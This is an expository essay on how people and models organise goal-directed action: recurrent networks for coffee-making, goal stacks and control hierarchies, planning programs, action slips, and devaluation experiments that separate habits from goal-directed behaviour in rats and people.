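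Botvinick and Plaut trained the network on four versions of a 37-step coffee routine and two versions of a 20-step tea routine. In some runs an extra input specified coffee or tea, but only at the first step. The trained network made no errors in 300 test runs. In the 100 runs without that input, it made coffee 55 times and tea 45 times.

The task contains long versions of the A-B-A-C problem. Adding sugar from a packet takes the same eleven actions in both drinks, ending with a stir. The network must then put the spoon down if it is making tea, but turn to the cream carton if it is making coffee and has not yet added cream. A system that used only a record of its past actions would have to look back twelve actions to tell which drink it was making. Sugar also dissolves, so a cup with cream in it looks the same whether or not it has been sweetened. The network's internal activity followed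 nearly the same course each time it added sugar, but shifted slightly depending on the drink. A similar shift marked whether the cup already contained sugar. After retraining, the network also served the waiter's three customers correctly.

The network also made mistakes like those people make. When the researchers added a little random noise to its internal activity, errors appeared mainly where one part of the task ended and another began. The network then tended to perform some other part of its training correctly but in the wrong place, such as adding cream to tea. It made this error more often when coffee had been the more frequent task in training. William James described a similar mistake in 1890, in which absent-minded people go to the bedroom to dress for dinner, take off one garment after another, and end up in bed.

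In the model, noise in the middle of a subtask led to more errors at the next transition than the same amount of noise near the end. Botvinick and Bylsma later tested this prediction by interrupting people as they repeatedly made coffee. As predicted, people made more errors after interruptions in the middle of a subtask.

With heavier noise, the network's behaviour became more fragmented and it increasingly left out actions. Among brain-damaged patients, those who make the most errors also have the highest proportion of omissions. The network reproduced this pattern, but the hierarchical model had not. Patients also repeat a whole subtask after doing something else in between, a mistake the hierarchical model had not made without special additions.

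The network did less well as an account of goals. It could look purposeful, as when it sipped until the cup was empty, but it had learned to do so by copying sequences that ended that way. In one noisy run, it took the lid off the sugar bowl, picked up a spoon, stirred the unsweetened coffee and carried on with the cream. People make such mistakes too, but they can also notice and correct them. Botvinick and Plaut accepted that planning, correcting errors and coordinating several tasks would probably require additions to the network, perhaps including a way to predict the results of actions. They also accepted that people sometimes use explicit goals, and suggested that extra units could represent them.

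Cooper and Shallice, who had proposed the hierarchical model, replied in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior* (2006). Using further simulations, they argued that only explicit schemas and goals that actually influence behaviour can account for its flexibility. Botvinick and Plaut answered in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On* (2006) that their critics had treated superficial details of the implementation as faults in the theory, and had underestimated what recurrent networks can compute.

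That answer is fair, but it makes the original network weaker evidence against goals. If such networks are powerful enough, one might learn to represent a goal across many units, so the lack of a unit labelled "goal" would not show that the goal was missing. The objection about flexibility also has some experimental support. *A Computational Model of Routine Procedural Memory* reports two experiments in which people readily adapted a routine to changed circumstances, and their choice of action depended on more than which steps had usually gone together. These results are hard to explain with a network that learned only by copying, though a network trained differently might do better. *A reinforcement model of sequential routine action* uses learning from reward to address both the goal problem and what it considers an implausible training method.

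Some later work combines the two approaches. *The Goal Circuit Model* (Cooper, Ruh and Mareschal, 2013) keeps a hierarchy and deliberate control from above, but also lets the surroundings trigger actions. In this account, control from above seems to become less necessary as a routine grows familiar. This is plausible for making coffee, which most people have done hundreds of times. The network is most convincing for such routines, so its success is weak evidence about how someone makes coffee for the first time in a stranger's kitchen.

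People therefore sometimes use Lashley's argument to support more than it establishes. Badre and Desrochers (2019), in *Hierarchical cognitive control and the frontal lobes*, cite him to support the claim that we hold an overarching goal in mind, such as making coffee, while we set and carry out subgoals like grinding the beans. That may be true of people, but the recurrence of actions shows only that something besides the present stimulus must influence the next action, and in the typing example a two-way switch is enough. To show that the person making coffee also has a goal, an experimenter would have to do something like hide the sugar and see whether she looks for honey, or tell her that the guest has left and see whether she stops making the coffee.

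## How does a nested plan keep a goal waiting while its parts are carried out?

Someone making coffee for a guest has to keep that purpose in mind while she looks for the sugar. In Miller, Galanter and Pribram's theory, the test-operate-test-exit unit (TOTE) does this at every level of a Plan. The unit tests whether a condition holds. If it does not, the unit operates to change the situation, then tests again. Once the condition holds, the unit exits and the next one starts.

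*Information Processing Theory (G. Miller)* gives hammering a nail as the classic example. The test is whether the nail is flush with the wood, and if it sticks up, the carpenter hammers. Hammering has parts of its own, because a hammer that is already down cannot strike. The "operate" step therefore contains two smaller TOTE units, one for lifting the hammer and one for bringing it down. A nail that needs two blows goes in like this:

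1. Is the nail flush? No.
2. Is the hammer up? No, so lift it. Is it up now? Yes.
3. Is the hammer down? No, so strike. Is it down now? Yes.
4. Is the nail flush? No, so repeat steps 2 and 3.
5. Is the nail flush? Yes, so stop.

During steps 2 and 3, nothing tests the nail. The plan keeps the goal of a flush nail as a place to return to, much as a computer program that calls a subroutine records the line where it will resume. Miller and his co-authors considered that the arrows in their diagrams might stand for a flow of energy or information. The waiting goal depends on a third reading, in which the arrows stand for control, meaning which instruction runs next.

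The nesting can go further. Gordon and Hobbs (2017), in *Plan Elements*, describe a workman who drives in one nail after another, so an outer unit would test whether any nails are left. He also stops now and then to wipe the sweat from his eyes, which is not part of driving nails, and then goes back to the nail. A full account therefore has to let a goal outside the plan suspend a unit partway through.

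Some higher goals do not have to wait. In *Reaching Into the Unknown*, Gozli and Dolcini (2018) point out that someone who flips a switch also turns on a bulb, brightens the room and makes her reading more comfortable. One movement achieves all four goals more or less at once. But when she goes home from work, the goal of being home has to last through a series of turns. The same skills could take her to a different destination, so turning left at the lights does not determine where she is going.

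### A goal stack for an afternoon's letters

The woman who decided over her toothbrush to answer her letters has a task with more levels than the nail. Here is how she might deal with the first of them:

| What she does | Active goal | Waiting goals, most recent first | The active goal ends when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes a letter from the tray | answer this letter | empty the tray | the answer is in the mailbox |
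| Reads it and starts writing | write the reply | answer this letter; empty the tray | she has signed the reply |
| Breaks off to look up a date | find the date | write the reply; answer this letter; empty the tray | she has the date |
| Finds the drawer locked and looks for the key | open the drawer | find the date; write the reply; answer this letter; empty the tray | the drawer opens |
| Looks through the file | find the date | write the reply; answer this letter; empty the tray | she has the date |
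| Returns to her half-finished sentence | write the reply | answer this letter; empty the tray | she has signed the reply |
| Finds an envelope and a stamp and goes out to the mailbox | answer this letter | empty the tray | the answer is in the mailbox |
| Looks at the tray | empty the tray | none | the tray is empty; if it is not, she takes another letter |

Whenever she needs something else first, she puts a new goal on top of the pile. When she achieves that goal, she removes it, and the one beneath becomes active again. Computer scientists call the pile a stack and the two operations pushing and popping. The last goal added is the first removed, which works for the letters because she can't read the file until the drawer is open or finish the sentence until she has the date.

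In a strict stack, the waiting goals have no effect until their turn comes. But Trach, McKim and Desrochers (2021) note in *Abstract Sequential Task Control is Facilitated by Practice and Embedded Motor Sequences* that psychologists generally call tasks such as cooking hierarchical because the higher levels affect performance at the lower ones.

Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, argued that psychologists had adopted the stack for convenience and later mistook it for a finding. Early researchers wanted to trace how people break problems up, so they assumed that a waiting goal would be available when needed. Two influential computer models of the mind included this assumption. In ACT*, goals stayed active without rehearsal, and in Soar the whole stack was always available. Other psychologists then drew on ACT* to argue that the mind stores intentions in a special state.

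Altmann and Trafton cite several results against a stack that loses nothing. When a task does not force a last-in, first-out order, people take up their goals in various orders. They also systematically forget certain kinds of goals, which is hard to explain with such a stack. When they do follow stack order, they can often infer it from their surroundings. The letter-writer has half a sentence on the desk and an open letter beside it, so she could reconstruct most of the table without remembering it.

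In Altmann and Trafton's model, a suspended goal is an ordinary memory, which fades. Old goals fade only gradually, so they compete with new ones. The most active goal directs behaviour, so a new goal has to become more active than any of the old ones. Strengthening it takes time, and a goal that is strengthened too much may take over later, after the person has finished with it. By the time she wants to resume a suspended goal, newer ones are more active, and she needs a cue to retrieve it. The cue has to be present when she suspends the goal, so that she can link the two, and again when she should resume it.

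They tested the model on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The player must clear away the others before moving the largest disc, so suspended goals accumulate quickly. A simulation with its goal stack switched off still fitted the times and errors of human players. People may therefore manage nested goals without a stack, at least in a puzzle whose pieces stay in view and can act as cues.

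### Powers's hierarchy of targets

In the same year as the TOTE, two physicists and a colleague published a hierarchy in which the higher goals do not wait their turn. Powers, Clark and McFarland (1960), in *A General Feedback Theory of Human Behavior*, started from the kind of loop found in a thermostat. A feedback signal *f* reflects some sensed quantity, and a reference signal *r* is the value that *f* should have. The error, *r* − *f*, drives the output, which changes the surroundings and so changes *f*. For a simple case, suppose the output is *G* times the error, and *f* is the output plus some outside disturbance *d*. The loop then settles at

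*f* = (*Gr* + *d*) / (*G* + 1)

If *G* is 50, a disturbance of 10 units shifts *f* by only about 0.2. The loop limits the shift without detecting the disturbance itself or choosing any action in advance.

Powers and colleagues arranged such loops in levels. Those at the bottom control the muscles and correspond largely to the spinal reflexes. A second-level loop sets the goals of first-level loops instead of moving muscles directly. Its output is their reference signal, and they do whatever is needed to match it. If several loops drove the same output instead, they would conflict. Mansell and Carey (2015), who champion the theory, give an example in *A perceptual control revolution?* of a tennis player who pursues the goal of winning a match by setting lower targets, such as keeping the ball in the court. All the levels run at once, and the higher ones keep adjusting the targets of the lower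 ones.

If something disturbs an action halfway through, a TOTE leaves the disturbance uncorrected until the next test, whereas Powers's loop starts to resist it at once. In experiments Powers published in 1978, people used a joystick to control a cursor, for example by keeping it in one place, while a computer pushed the cursor about at random. Their movements typically correlated weakly with the cursor's position but strongly with the computer's pushes, which they were cancelling out. Richard Marken, in his foreword to Powers's *Living Control Systems* (1989), complains that most psychologists had put this sort of variation in people's actions down to statistical noise, when it is what makes the results of those actions so consistent. But a TOTE that cycled several times a second would produce nearly the same movements, so tracking experiments rule out only a slow TOTE.

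The contrast is clearer in the letters example. Suppose that while she is looking for the key to the drawer, a colleague calls out that he has already answered this letter. In a strict stack, the goal of answering the letter isn't tested again until she has found the key and the date and finished the reply. In Powers's hierarchy, the error at the higher level disappears, the targets below it change, and she stops looking, as most people would. A programmer could get the same result from a stack by testing every waiting goal at each step. Altmann and Trafton think the 1960 book assumed something like this, because in it a person's wish to be a good citizen guides her at the same time as her wish to help one particular beggar.

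Waiting is harder for Powers's theory to explain. The tray is full all morning, so a loop whose target is an empty tray has an error from breakfast onwards and should act on it. Something above that loop has to block its output or change its target until after lunch. Order is also hard to explain, because if all the loops run at once, nothing stops her sealing the envelope before the letter is inside. Powers later added levels that control sequences and programs of steps, and at those levels his hierarchy looks much more like a Plan. As evidence for levels, Mansell and Carey cite a finding that people take longer to control a more complex perception even when the movement is the same. This fits the theory, but most theories would predict that a harder judgement takes longer.

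### Hierarchical plans in computer programs

Sacerdoti (1975), in *A Structure For Plans and Behavior*, described NOAH, a set of planning programs written at SRI, a research institute in California. NOAH began with a one-step plan, in effect "achieve the goal". It expanded that step into more detailed ones, then expanded those in turn. It kept every level of the plan, from outline to details, in a single data structure called the procedural net.

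Keeping the outline helped NOAH guide a person through a task. It could give a skilled worker a broad instruction and a beginner the separate steps beneath it. If something unexpected happened, it could resume planning from the point the work had reached. It could also add detail that the original plan had left out, so it partly matched the mixture of advance planning and improvisation that the letter-writer seems to use.

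NOAH also left steps unordered until there was a reason to order them. In a well-known example from Sacerdoti's work, the goals are to paint the ceiling and paint the ladder. If the painter paints the ladder first, she can't climb it while the paint is wet. A program that takes the goals in the order given may make this mistake. NOAH left the order open, detected the conflict as it filled in the details, and put the ceiling first.

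Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh took a different approach in *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs* (1999). They worked on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. They wanted it to be able to choose something like "go to the door" as if it were a single action, and they called such a unit an option. An option has three parts:

- a set of situations in which it may start;
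- a policy, which selects actions while it runs;
- a stopping condition, which gives the probability that it ends in each situation.

A program can compare options by the value of where they lead. The value of a situation *s*, if the program always picks the best option *o*, is

*V*(*s*) = maxₒ E[*R* + γᵏ *V*(*s*′)]

Here *R* is the reward the program collects while the option runs, *k* is the number of steps the option takes, and *s*′ is the situation in which it ends. The factor γ, which is less than 1, makes later rewards count for less, including those within *R*, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. In one demonstration, the program had to navigate four connected rooms on a grid. Information about the goal's location spread outwards one square per round of calculation when only single steps were available, and a whole room per round when the program had options for walking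 to each doorway.

Options need less memory than a stack to keep a goal waiting. While "go to the doorway" runs, the program has to store which option it is carrying out. When the option ends, a higher policy can choose the next one from the present situation alone, without a record of what it was doing before. The letter-writer could do the same if she could see from her desk that she should finish the reply. This works only while the situation shows what remains to be done. In the coffee example, it fails because once the sugar has dissolved, the coffee looks the same as it did before the sugar was added.

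The definition does not mention goals either, so an option can stop at a doorway or after ten steps, wherever the program happens to be. Sutton, Precup and Singh also showed that a program with accurate values never does worse overall if it interrupts an option whenever switching to another is worth more than continuing, compared with letting every option finish. Interrupting options this way would let the program respond to the colleague's news, though people commit to their plans more firmly.

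### What nesting saves

Suppose a person has a task that takes 12 steps, with 4 choices at each. There are 4¹², or 16,777,216, possible sequences. If she knows two situations she must pass through, one after the fourth step and the other after the eighth, she can work out each stage separately. That leaves 3 × 4⁴, or 768, sequences to try, about 22,000 times fewer.

The calculation assumes that she already knows the right subgoals and can reach each from the last in four steps. It also assumes that any way of finishing one stage is an equally good start for the next. Even then, the best route through her subgoals may not be the best route overall. The larger number is also a worst case, because it assumes a search that keeps no record of the situations already reached. With such a record, a search through a task with only 1,000 different situations would examine at most 4,000 moves, even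 without subgoals.

Subgoals shorten the search even when she is unsure what they are. Suppose she has 100 candidates for the situation after step 4 and another 100 for the one after step 8. She tries 256 sequences from the start and 256 from each of the 200 candidates, or 51,456 in total. This is far more than the 768 she would try if she knew both subgoals, but only about 0.3% of the 16.8 million she would try without subgoals.

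Interference between subgoals is more damaging. In a puzzle that Gerald Sussman made famous at MIT in the early 1970s, block C sits on block A, and block B stands beside them. The aim is a tower with A on B and B on C. A program that treats these as two separate goals has problems with either order. If it first moves C aside and puts A on B, it has to take A off again to move B. If it first puts B on C, A is left under both. The solution is to start on the first goal by moving C aside, put B on C, and then return to the first goal by putting A on B. In the 12-step task, if only one combination of solutions to the three stages works, she may have to try 256 × 256 × 256 combinations, which is again 16,777,216.

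Nesting can also limit the damage from interruptions. Herbert Simon illustrated this in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) with two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches each had 1,000 parts. If Tempus put down an unfinished watch to answer the telephone, it fell to pieces. Hora built stable units of ten parts, joined ten of these into a larger unit, and joined ten of those into a watch, so when he answered a call he lost only the unit he was assembling.

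Suppose the telephone has a one in a hundred chance of ringing each time a watchmaker adds a part. Tempus completes a watch without a call in about 43 of every million attempts, and needs about 2.3 million additions on average to finish one. Hora has to assemble 111 units for each watch, but needs only about 1,170 additions. Simon estimated that Tempus would take about 4,000 times as long as Hora, but the full calculation gives about 2,000.

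Nesting protects a plan from interruption only if the finished parts last. A signed letter is still there after a telephone call, but a sum done in the head may be forgotten. Hora loses his unfinished work, so a call sets him back most just before he completes a unit. The people making coffee in Botvinick and Bylsma's study instead did worse after interruptions in the middle of a subtask. What they had done so far was still on the table, so they had presumably lost track of what came next rather than any work.

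### Forgotten purposes, captured actions and goal neglect

*Attention to Action* (Norman and Shallice, 1980) offers a theory of how people keep track of several activities and why they sometimes fail. It too mentions someone writing a letter, perhaps while listening to music, talking and drinking. In the theory, each well-learned activity has a set of schemas. A schema can be dormant (in memory but without effect), activated (ready to run) or selected (controlling what the person does). Selecting the schema for driving, for example, activates those for steering, stopping and overtaking. These wait together, in no fixed order, until the right conditions arise on the road.

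Norman and Shallice called the competition between schemas contention scheduling, and Cooper and Shallice later simulated it in their coffee-making model. A schema receives activation from the larger activity, from the person's motives, and from how well the situation matches its trigger conditions. When the total passes a threshold, the schema takes control and normally keeps control until it reaches its goal or is blocked.

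Deliberate attention comes from a separate supervisory system, which can increase or decrease a schema's activation but can't select a schema directly. Routine actions don't require this attention, but people need it to plan, deal with problems, carry out new, dangerous or difficult tasks, and resist habits or temptations. It matters most at the beginning and end of an action. In some experiments, people making a movement responded more slowly to a signal at the start or end of the movement than in the middle. This is consistent with the tendency for slips to occur when people move from one part of a task to the next.

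If attention lapses at such a point, a more familiar activity can take over. The psychologist James Reason described a man who went to the garage to drive to work and found that he had put on his Wellington boots and gardening jacket. Norman and Shallice call such a slip a capture error when the unintended activity resembles the intended one and is more frequent. They add that several weak causes may combine. Neither the sight of the boots nor a wish to stay at home may have been enough by itself. They suggest that William James's man who ended up in bed may likewise not have been looking forward to his dinner.

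One of the two authors had a similar lapse. He had decided not to take another bite of a very rich dessert, but his attention wandered briefly and he ate the cake. On their account, deciding not to do something leaves the schema for doing it in place, so the person has to keep suppressing it. When she stops, the ordinary competition between schemas resumes.

People can also forget a goal without any rival activity taking over. Someone may complete a step, such as walking from her desk into the next room, and forget what it was for. Under Altmann and Trafton's model, this can happen because she formed the goal at her desk and the cues she linked to it are still there. Going back to those cues should therefore help her remember.

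A related mistake is to forget a step that comes after the main goal has been met, such as taking the original out of a photocopier. Once the person has the copies she came for, little keeps the last step active. Putting that step earlier can prevent the mistake. Many cash machines return the card before the money, so the customer still has a reason to stay when the card comes out.

In goal neglect, people fail to act on a goal even though they still know what it is. John Duncan and colleagues demonstrated it in *Intelligence and the Frontal Lobe* (1996). Participants watched pairs of characters appear side by side and read out the letters on one side only. Towards the end of each series, a plus sign meant that they should attend to the right side from then on, and a minus sign meant the left. Some people ignored the sign and carried on as before, even though they could state the rule correctly.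 This was especially common in patients with frontal lobe damage and in people who scored low on a reasoning test.

A stack does not easily explain this, because a goal is either on it or not. In Norman and Shallice's theory, a person can remember a goal that has too little activation to affect what she does. They had already suggested that damage to the front part of the frontal lobes impairs the supervisory system. In one of their examples, a card-sorting test, the correct rule changes partway through, and patients with frontal damage tend to keep sorting by the old rule even when told they are wrong. Such patients are also unusually distractible. Norman and Shallice attribute these seemingly opposite problems to the same loss of supervision. Without it, a schema that is much stronger than its rivals keeps control when it should give way, and when several schemas are about equally strong,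 control passes easily from one to another.

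## How do experiments tell goal-directed action from habit?

A rat that presses a lever because it wants a food pellet can make the same movements as one that presses out of habit because the lever is there, so watching more closely does little to tell them apart. Experimenters therefore change one of the two things on which goal-directed action depends. They either make the animal stop wanting the outcome or make the action stop affecting whether the animal gets it.

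### Making the reward unwanted

The standard test is outcome devaluation, in which an experimenter makes a reward unwanted and then checks whether the animal still does what used to earn it. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, ran an early successful version with hungry rats. It had three stages:

1. **Training.** The rats pressed a lever to earn one kind of food, either sugar pellets or grain pellets. They also received the other kind free, whatever they did.
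2. **Devaluation.** With the lever out of reach, the experimenters made the rats ill after eating one of the foods, until they refused it. For one group this was the food they had earned, and for a control group it was the free food.
3. **Test.** The lever came back, but pressing it produced nothing.

The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than the control rats. Both groups had been ill and had learned to refuse a food, so neither sickness nor a general loss of appetite explains the difference. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

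The last stage has no pellets because a rat that pressed and got a pellet that now tasted foul could learn on the spot to press less, even if it had never expected a pellet. For example, in Turner and Balleine's *Stimulus control of habits* (2023), rats tested without pellets pressed equally often whether or not the food had become aversive. When the pellets returned, the two groups still pressed equally in the opening minutes, before the first pellet arrived. After that, the rats with the aversion pressed less than the others.

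In a test without pellets, a rat has never experienced the lever and the bad food together. To press less, it has to combine two things it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now unpleasant. The rats in the Y-maze also had to combine what they knew about a place with hunger or thirst that came later.

### What long training changes

Adams reported in 1982 that extended training can abolish the effect of devaluation. Rats received a pellet for every lever press. Those that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after devaluation, but those that had earned 500 pressed about as much as before, even though they would have refused to eat the pellets. *The Differential Effects of the Amount of Training* reports a similar result in mice, which pressed less for a devalued reward only if their training had been short.

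Dickinson argued in 1985 that the amount of training matters only because it changes what the rat experiences. A practised rat presses at a steady rate, so it no longer experiences what happens when it presses more or less. He suggested that without this experience, the rat's knowledge of the connection between pressing and food weakens.

Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, support this by comparing two ways of delivering pellets. On a ratio schedule, each press has a fixed chance of producing a pellet. On an interval schedule, a pellet becomes available after a certain time, and the next press delivers it. If one press in 20 produces a pellet on average, a rat that doubles its rate from 20 to 40 presses a minute gets two pellets a minute instead of one. If a pellet instead becomes available about 30 seconds after the last one, the same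 increase in pressing raises the rate only from about 1.8 pellets a minute to 1.9.

In 1983 Dickinson and his colleagues trained some rats on a ratio schedule and others on an interval schedule, matching the chance that a press would produce a pellet. Devaluation reduced pressing only in the rats trained on the ratio schedule. The result was the same when they matched pellets per minute instead. The first attempts at devaluation experiments, in the 1970s, all failed, possibly because they used interval schedules.

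After devaluation, the ratio-trained rats still pressed about as often as the interval-trained rats. From this, Perez and Dickinson infer that habit and goal-directed control add together. On that view, a rat can press partly for the pellet and partly out of habit, and devaluation removes only the pressing for the pellet.

Long training does not always produce habits, even in rats. One group of rats remained sensitive to devaluation throughout 20 sessions on an interval schedule. Rats that could choose between two levers producing different foods also remained sensitive, perhaps because switching between the levers kept changing how often they pressed each one. The number of rewarded presses is therefore a poor guide to whether an action has become a habit.

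### Breaking the link between action and reward

Goal-directed action also depends on a belief that the action brings about the outcome. Contingency degradation tests this belief by making food just as likely without the action as with it, while leaving the food as attractive as ever. In 1980 Lynn Hammond gave rats a fixed chance of food for the first press in each second, then added a chance of free food at the end of any second without a press. If both chances are 5%, a rat gets about three pellets a minute whether it presses every second or not at all. Hammond's rats largely stopped pressing when the two chances were equal.

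But free food also takes time to eat, which leaves less time for pressing. Balleine and Dickinson dealt with this in 1998 by using two foods. Their rats earned one food with 5% of presses, and then also got free food with a 5% chance in each second without a press. The free food was the kind they were earning for some rats and a different kind for others. Rats pressed more when it was different, although both groups had free food to eat. So the rats seem to have kept track of which food their pressing produced, as well as how much food there was.

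Unlike in the devaluation test, the animal receives food during this test, so it can learn while being tested. This test is therefore a less direct measure of what the animal already knew, and most research on habits has relied on devaluation.

### Planning with a model and storing a total

Computer scientists distinguish two ways an animal or an artificial learner could value its actions. A model-based learner, or planner, has a world model, which is information about what each action leads to. To choose, it multiplies the probability of each outcome by what that outcome is worth now. A model-free learner stores, or caches, a single number for each action, based on the rewards that followed that action in the past.

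Suppose a rat can press a lever, which gives a pellet with probability 0.8, or pull a chain, which gives sucrose with probability 0.6. Both foods are worth 10 units to it. An experimenter then makes the pellets unpleasant, so that their value falls to 1, while the rat is away from the lever:

| | Planner | Cached values |
|---|---|---|
| Lever, before | 0.8 × 10 = 8 | 8 |
| Chain, before | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 6 |
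| Lever, after | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 8 |
| Chain, after | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 6 |

Back at the lever, the planner compares 0.8 for the lever with 6 for the chain and switches to the chain at once. The cached-value learner still has 8 for the lever and 6 for the chain, so it keeps pressing. It stored only the product, without the two numbers that were multiplied to get it, so it has no record that the 8 depended on pellets.

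A cached-value learner can change the lever's stored value only by pressing it and seeing what follows. Suppose that, as in Lind's simulations, each result moves the stored value a fifth of the way towards the reward received. If pellets are still delivered, a press brings 0.8 units of reward on average, so the lever's value falls from 8 to about 6.6 after one press and 5.4 after two. By then the chain has the higher value, so the cached-value learner has switched to it too. An experimenter who left the pellets in the test could easily mistake this switch for planning.

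When presses bring no pellets, the lever's value still falls, from 8 to 6.4 and then 5.1. But it falls just as fast in a control animal whose pellets have not been devalued. A drop in pressing during the test is therefore not evidence of planning by itself. The experimenter has to show that pressing drops further in animals whose food was devalued than in controls.

If planning is so much more accurate, it is not obvious why an animal would ever do without it. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, propose that planning takes time in which the animal could be earning something. In their model, the animal works out an action's value afresh only if

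*VPI* > *R̄*τ

Here *VPI* is how much better the animal expects to do if it knows the action's exact value, *R̄* is its recent average reward per second, and τ is the planning time in seconds. An animal that earns 2 units a second and needs half a second to plan will plan only if it expects to gain more than 1 unit by doing so.

Early in training the stored values are uncertain, so planning is worth the delay. After long training they are precise, and planning seems to add little. Devaluation away from the lever doesn't make the stored values less certain, so the overtrained animal doesn't detect a reason to resume planning. The model also predicts that an animal will keep planning when two options are equally good, because even a small error in their values could change which one seems better. To support the assumption that planning takes time, Keramati and colleagues cite rats that pause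 at a junction in a maze and look from one path to the other. The rats do this less as they learn the maze.

### A cached value is not a stimulus-response link

Cached values differ from habits, although researchers often treat them as a mathematical version of habit and neither responds to devaluation. In the strict theory of habit, which goes back to Edward Thorndike, reward strengthens the link between a situation and a response, but the animal keeps no record of the reward. A cached value is a record of how much reward followed a response, which lets the learner rank its options, as Lind's simulated ravens did when they chose a bottle cap over a snack.

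Cached values and links that strengthen with repetition can also lead to different choices. If a rat has pressed a lever 500 times for a small reward and pulled a chain 50 times for a large one, the chain has the higher cached value, but the lever has the stronger link.

Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, built habit into a model of human choices. The habit depends on how often a person has made a choice, regardless of the outcome. For example, if someone has pressed two keys in a certain order 100 times and followed them with a particular third key on 90 of those occasions, the habitual tendency to press that third key is 0.9. The results favoured a habit whose influence grew with repetition over one whose influence stayed constant.

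There is also evidence that a failure to respond to devaluation may have little to do with cached values. In *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) had 90 people play a game for gold and silver coins. Each choice usually led to one picture but led to another on 30% of trials, and each picture had its own slowly changing chance of yielding a coin. If a choice led to its less common picture and then a coin, a cached-value learner would repeat the choice because it was followed by a coin, whereas a planner would tend to switch because the other choice was more likely to lead back to that picture.

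After 200 trials, Gillan and colleagues told the players that the container for one kind of coin was full, making any more of those coins worthless. Every choice cost a cent, so playing for them now lost money. People who had learned more like planners were better at stopping, while the tendency to simply repeat rewarded choices made almost no difference. Those who kept playing for worthless coins therefore tended to show weak planning rather than unusually strong caching. A devaluation test alone cannot distinguish weak planning from strong caching, because either could leave someone responding as before.

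### Habits as sequences inside a plan

In 2012 Amir Dezfouli and Bernard Balleine argued that psychologists did not need cached values to explain habits. One of their reasons came from contingency degradation tests. Food keeps arriving in these tests, so a cached-value learner should adjust to the new arrangement, but animals with well-established habits often do not.

They proposed instead that a habit is a practised sequence of actions. A goal-directed process selects the whole sequence, which then runs unchecked, as when the letter-writer writes the old address. A rat's sequence might be to press the lever and go to the food tray.

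Dezfouli, Balleine and Nura Lingawi later used this to explain devaluation. If the pellet lies inside a sequence that the rat treats as one step, higher-level planning may not take into account that the pellet has lost its value. As evidence, they reported that overtrained rats became sensitive to devaluation again during a long test without rewards. They suggested that the sequence had broken up into single actions, which the rats could evaluate separately. A cached-value account does not readily explain why sensitivity returns. The sequence account also fits the finding that people's slips tend to occur between the parts of a task, when they have to choose what to do next.

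The evidence from experiments on longer sequences is more mixed. Wagner and colleagues had 60 people press keys in response to targets on a screen, with only 600 milliseconds for each. In half the blocks, the targets followed a repeating sequence of 12 positions, which most people learned without noticing. Occasionally two targets appeared together, and people could choose either one. One paid off 80% of the time and the other 20%. The practised sequence influenced their choices, as Dezfouli and Balleine would expect. But people suppressed that influence when the sequence led to the worse target and used it when the sequence led to the better one. So a learned sequence does not have to run to its end regardless of the outcome, at least when the screen shows that something is different.

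An older experiment on rats fits less well. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, first for water and then for sucrose. They made half the rats ill straight after the sucrose and the rest six hours later, too late to put them off it. In the test, the rats with the aversion did the first action as often as the others but did the second less. If they had been choosing the whole sequence by its outcome, they should have started it less often too. They cut back on the first action only if they had tasted the sucrose again before the test.

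Balleine and colleagues conclude that different processes control the two actions. The reward's loss of value directly affects the action closest to it, while the earlier action depends on what the animal has learned by tasting. But the experiment is a weak test of the sequence theory, because the rats could repeat the first action as often as they liked before moving on to the second, and so may never have joined the two into one unit. The result still shows that an experimenter who measures only one step can reach the wrong conclusion about whether a rat's behaviour is goal-directed.

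### Why habits are hard to produce in the laboratory

For several years, one experiment was the main evidence that long training makes people insensitive to devaluation. Elizabeth Tricomi and her colleagues (2009) had 31 people press keys for two snacks while lying in a brain scanner. Some trained for one day and others for three. Everyone then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. In a test without rewards, the one-day group pressed less for that snack, but the three-day group did not.

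de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, tried five times to produce a similar effect and failed each time. In one experiment, 74 students pressed foot pedals to prevent electric shocks to their wrists. Some had two practice trials with each warning signal and others had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that no more shocks would come there. A second experiment replaced the shocks with a loud noise, a third used a task designed to catch slips, and the last two repeated the snack experiment. In none of them did more training lead to stronger habits.

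This matters for psychiatry because people with obsessive-compulsive disorder do poorly on such tests, and researchers had often blamed overactive habits. De Wit and colleagues point out that if practice does not change performance on these tests, the patients' difficulty may lie in goal-directed control instead.

Two other teams, led by Eva Pool and Rani Gera, also repeated the snack experiment and found no effect of extra training. But most people in both groups hardly changed their behaviour after eating their fill. The teams proposed that the task created habits within one day, so two more days could add little.

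*The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, July 2026) offers a simpler explanation, which is that many of those people may still have wanted the snack. Someone who is full knows she doesn't have to eat what she earns, and may plan to have it later. In the lever example, if the pellet's value falls only from 10 to 8, the planner compares 6.4 with 6 and stays with the lever, so its behaviour looks exactly like a habit.

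To make the loss of value harder to miss, a further experiment replaced the snacks with pictures of gold bars and diamonds that added to a cash payment. After training, a message announced that one of the two would now take money away. The analysis included 107 students, of whom 55 had trained for one day and 52 for three. Longer training again produced no sign of stronger habits. Of the 52 students trained for three days, 40 clearly changed their behaviour, compared with 31 of the 55 trained for one day. Across both groups, 71 students clearly changed their behaviour and most of the other 36 changed it a little, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that one day of training had already created strong habits.

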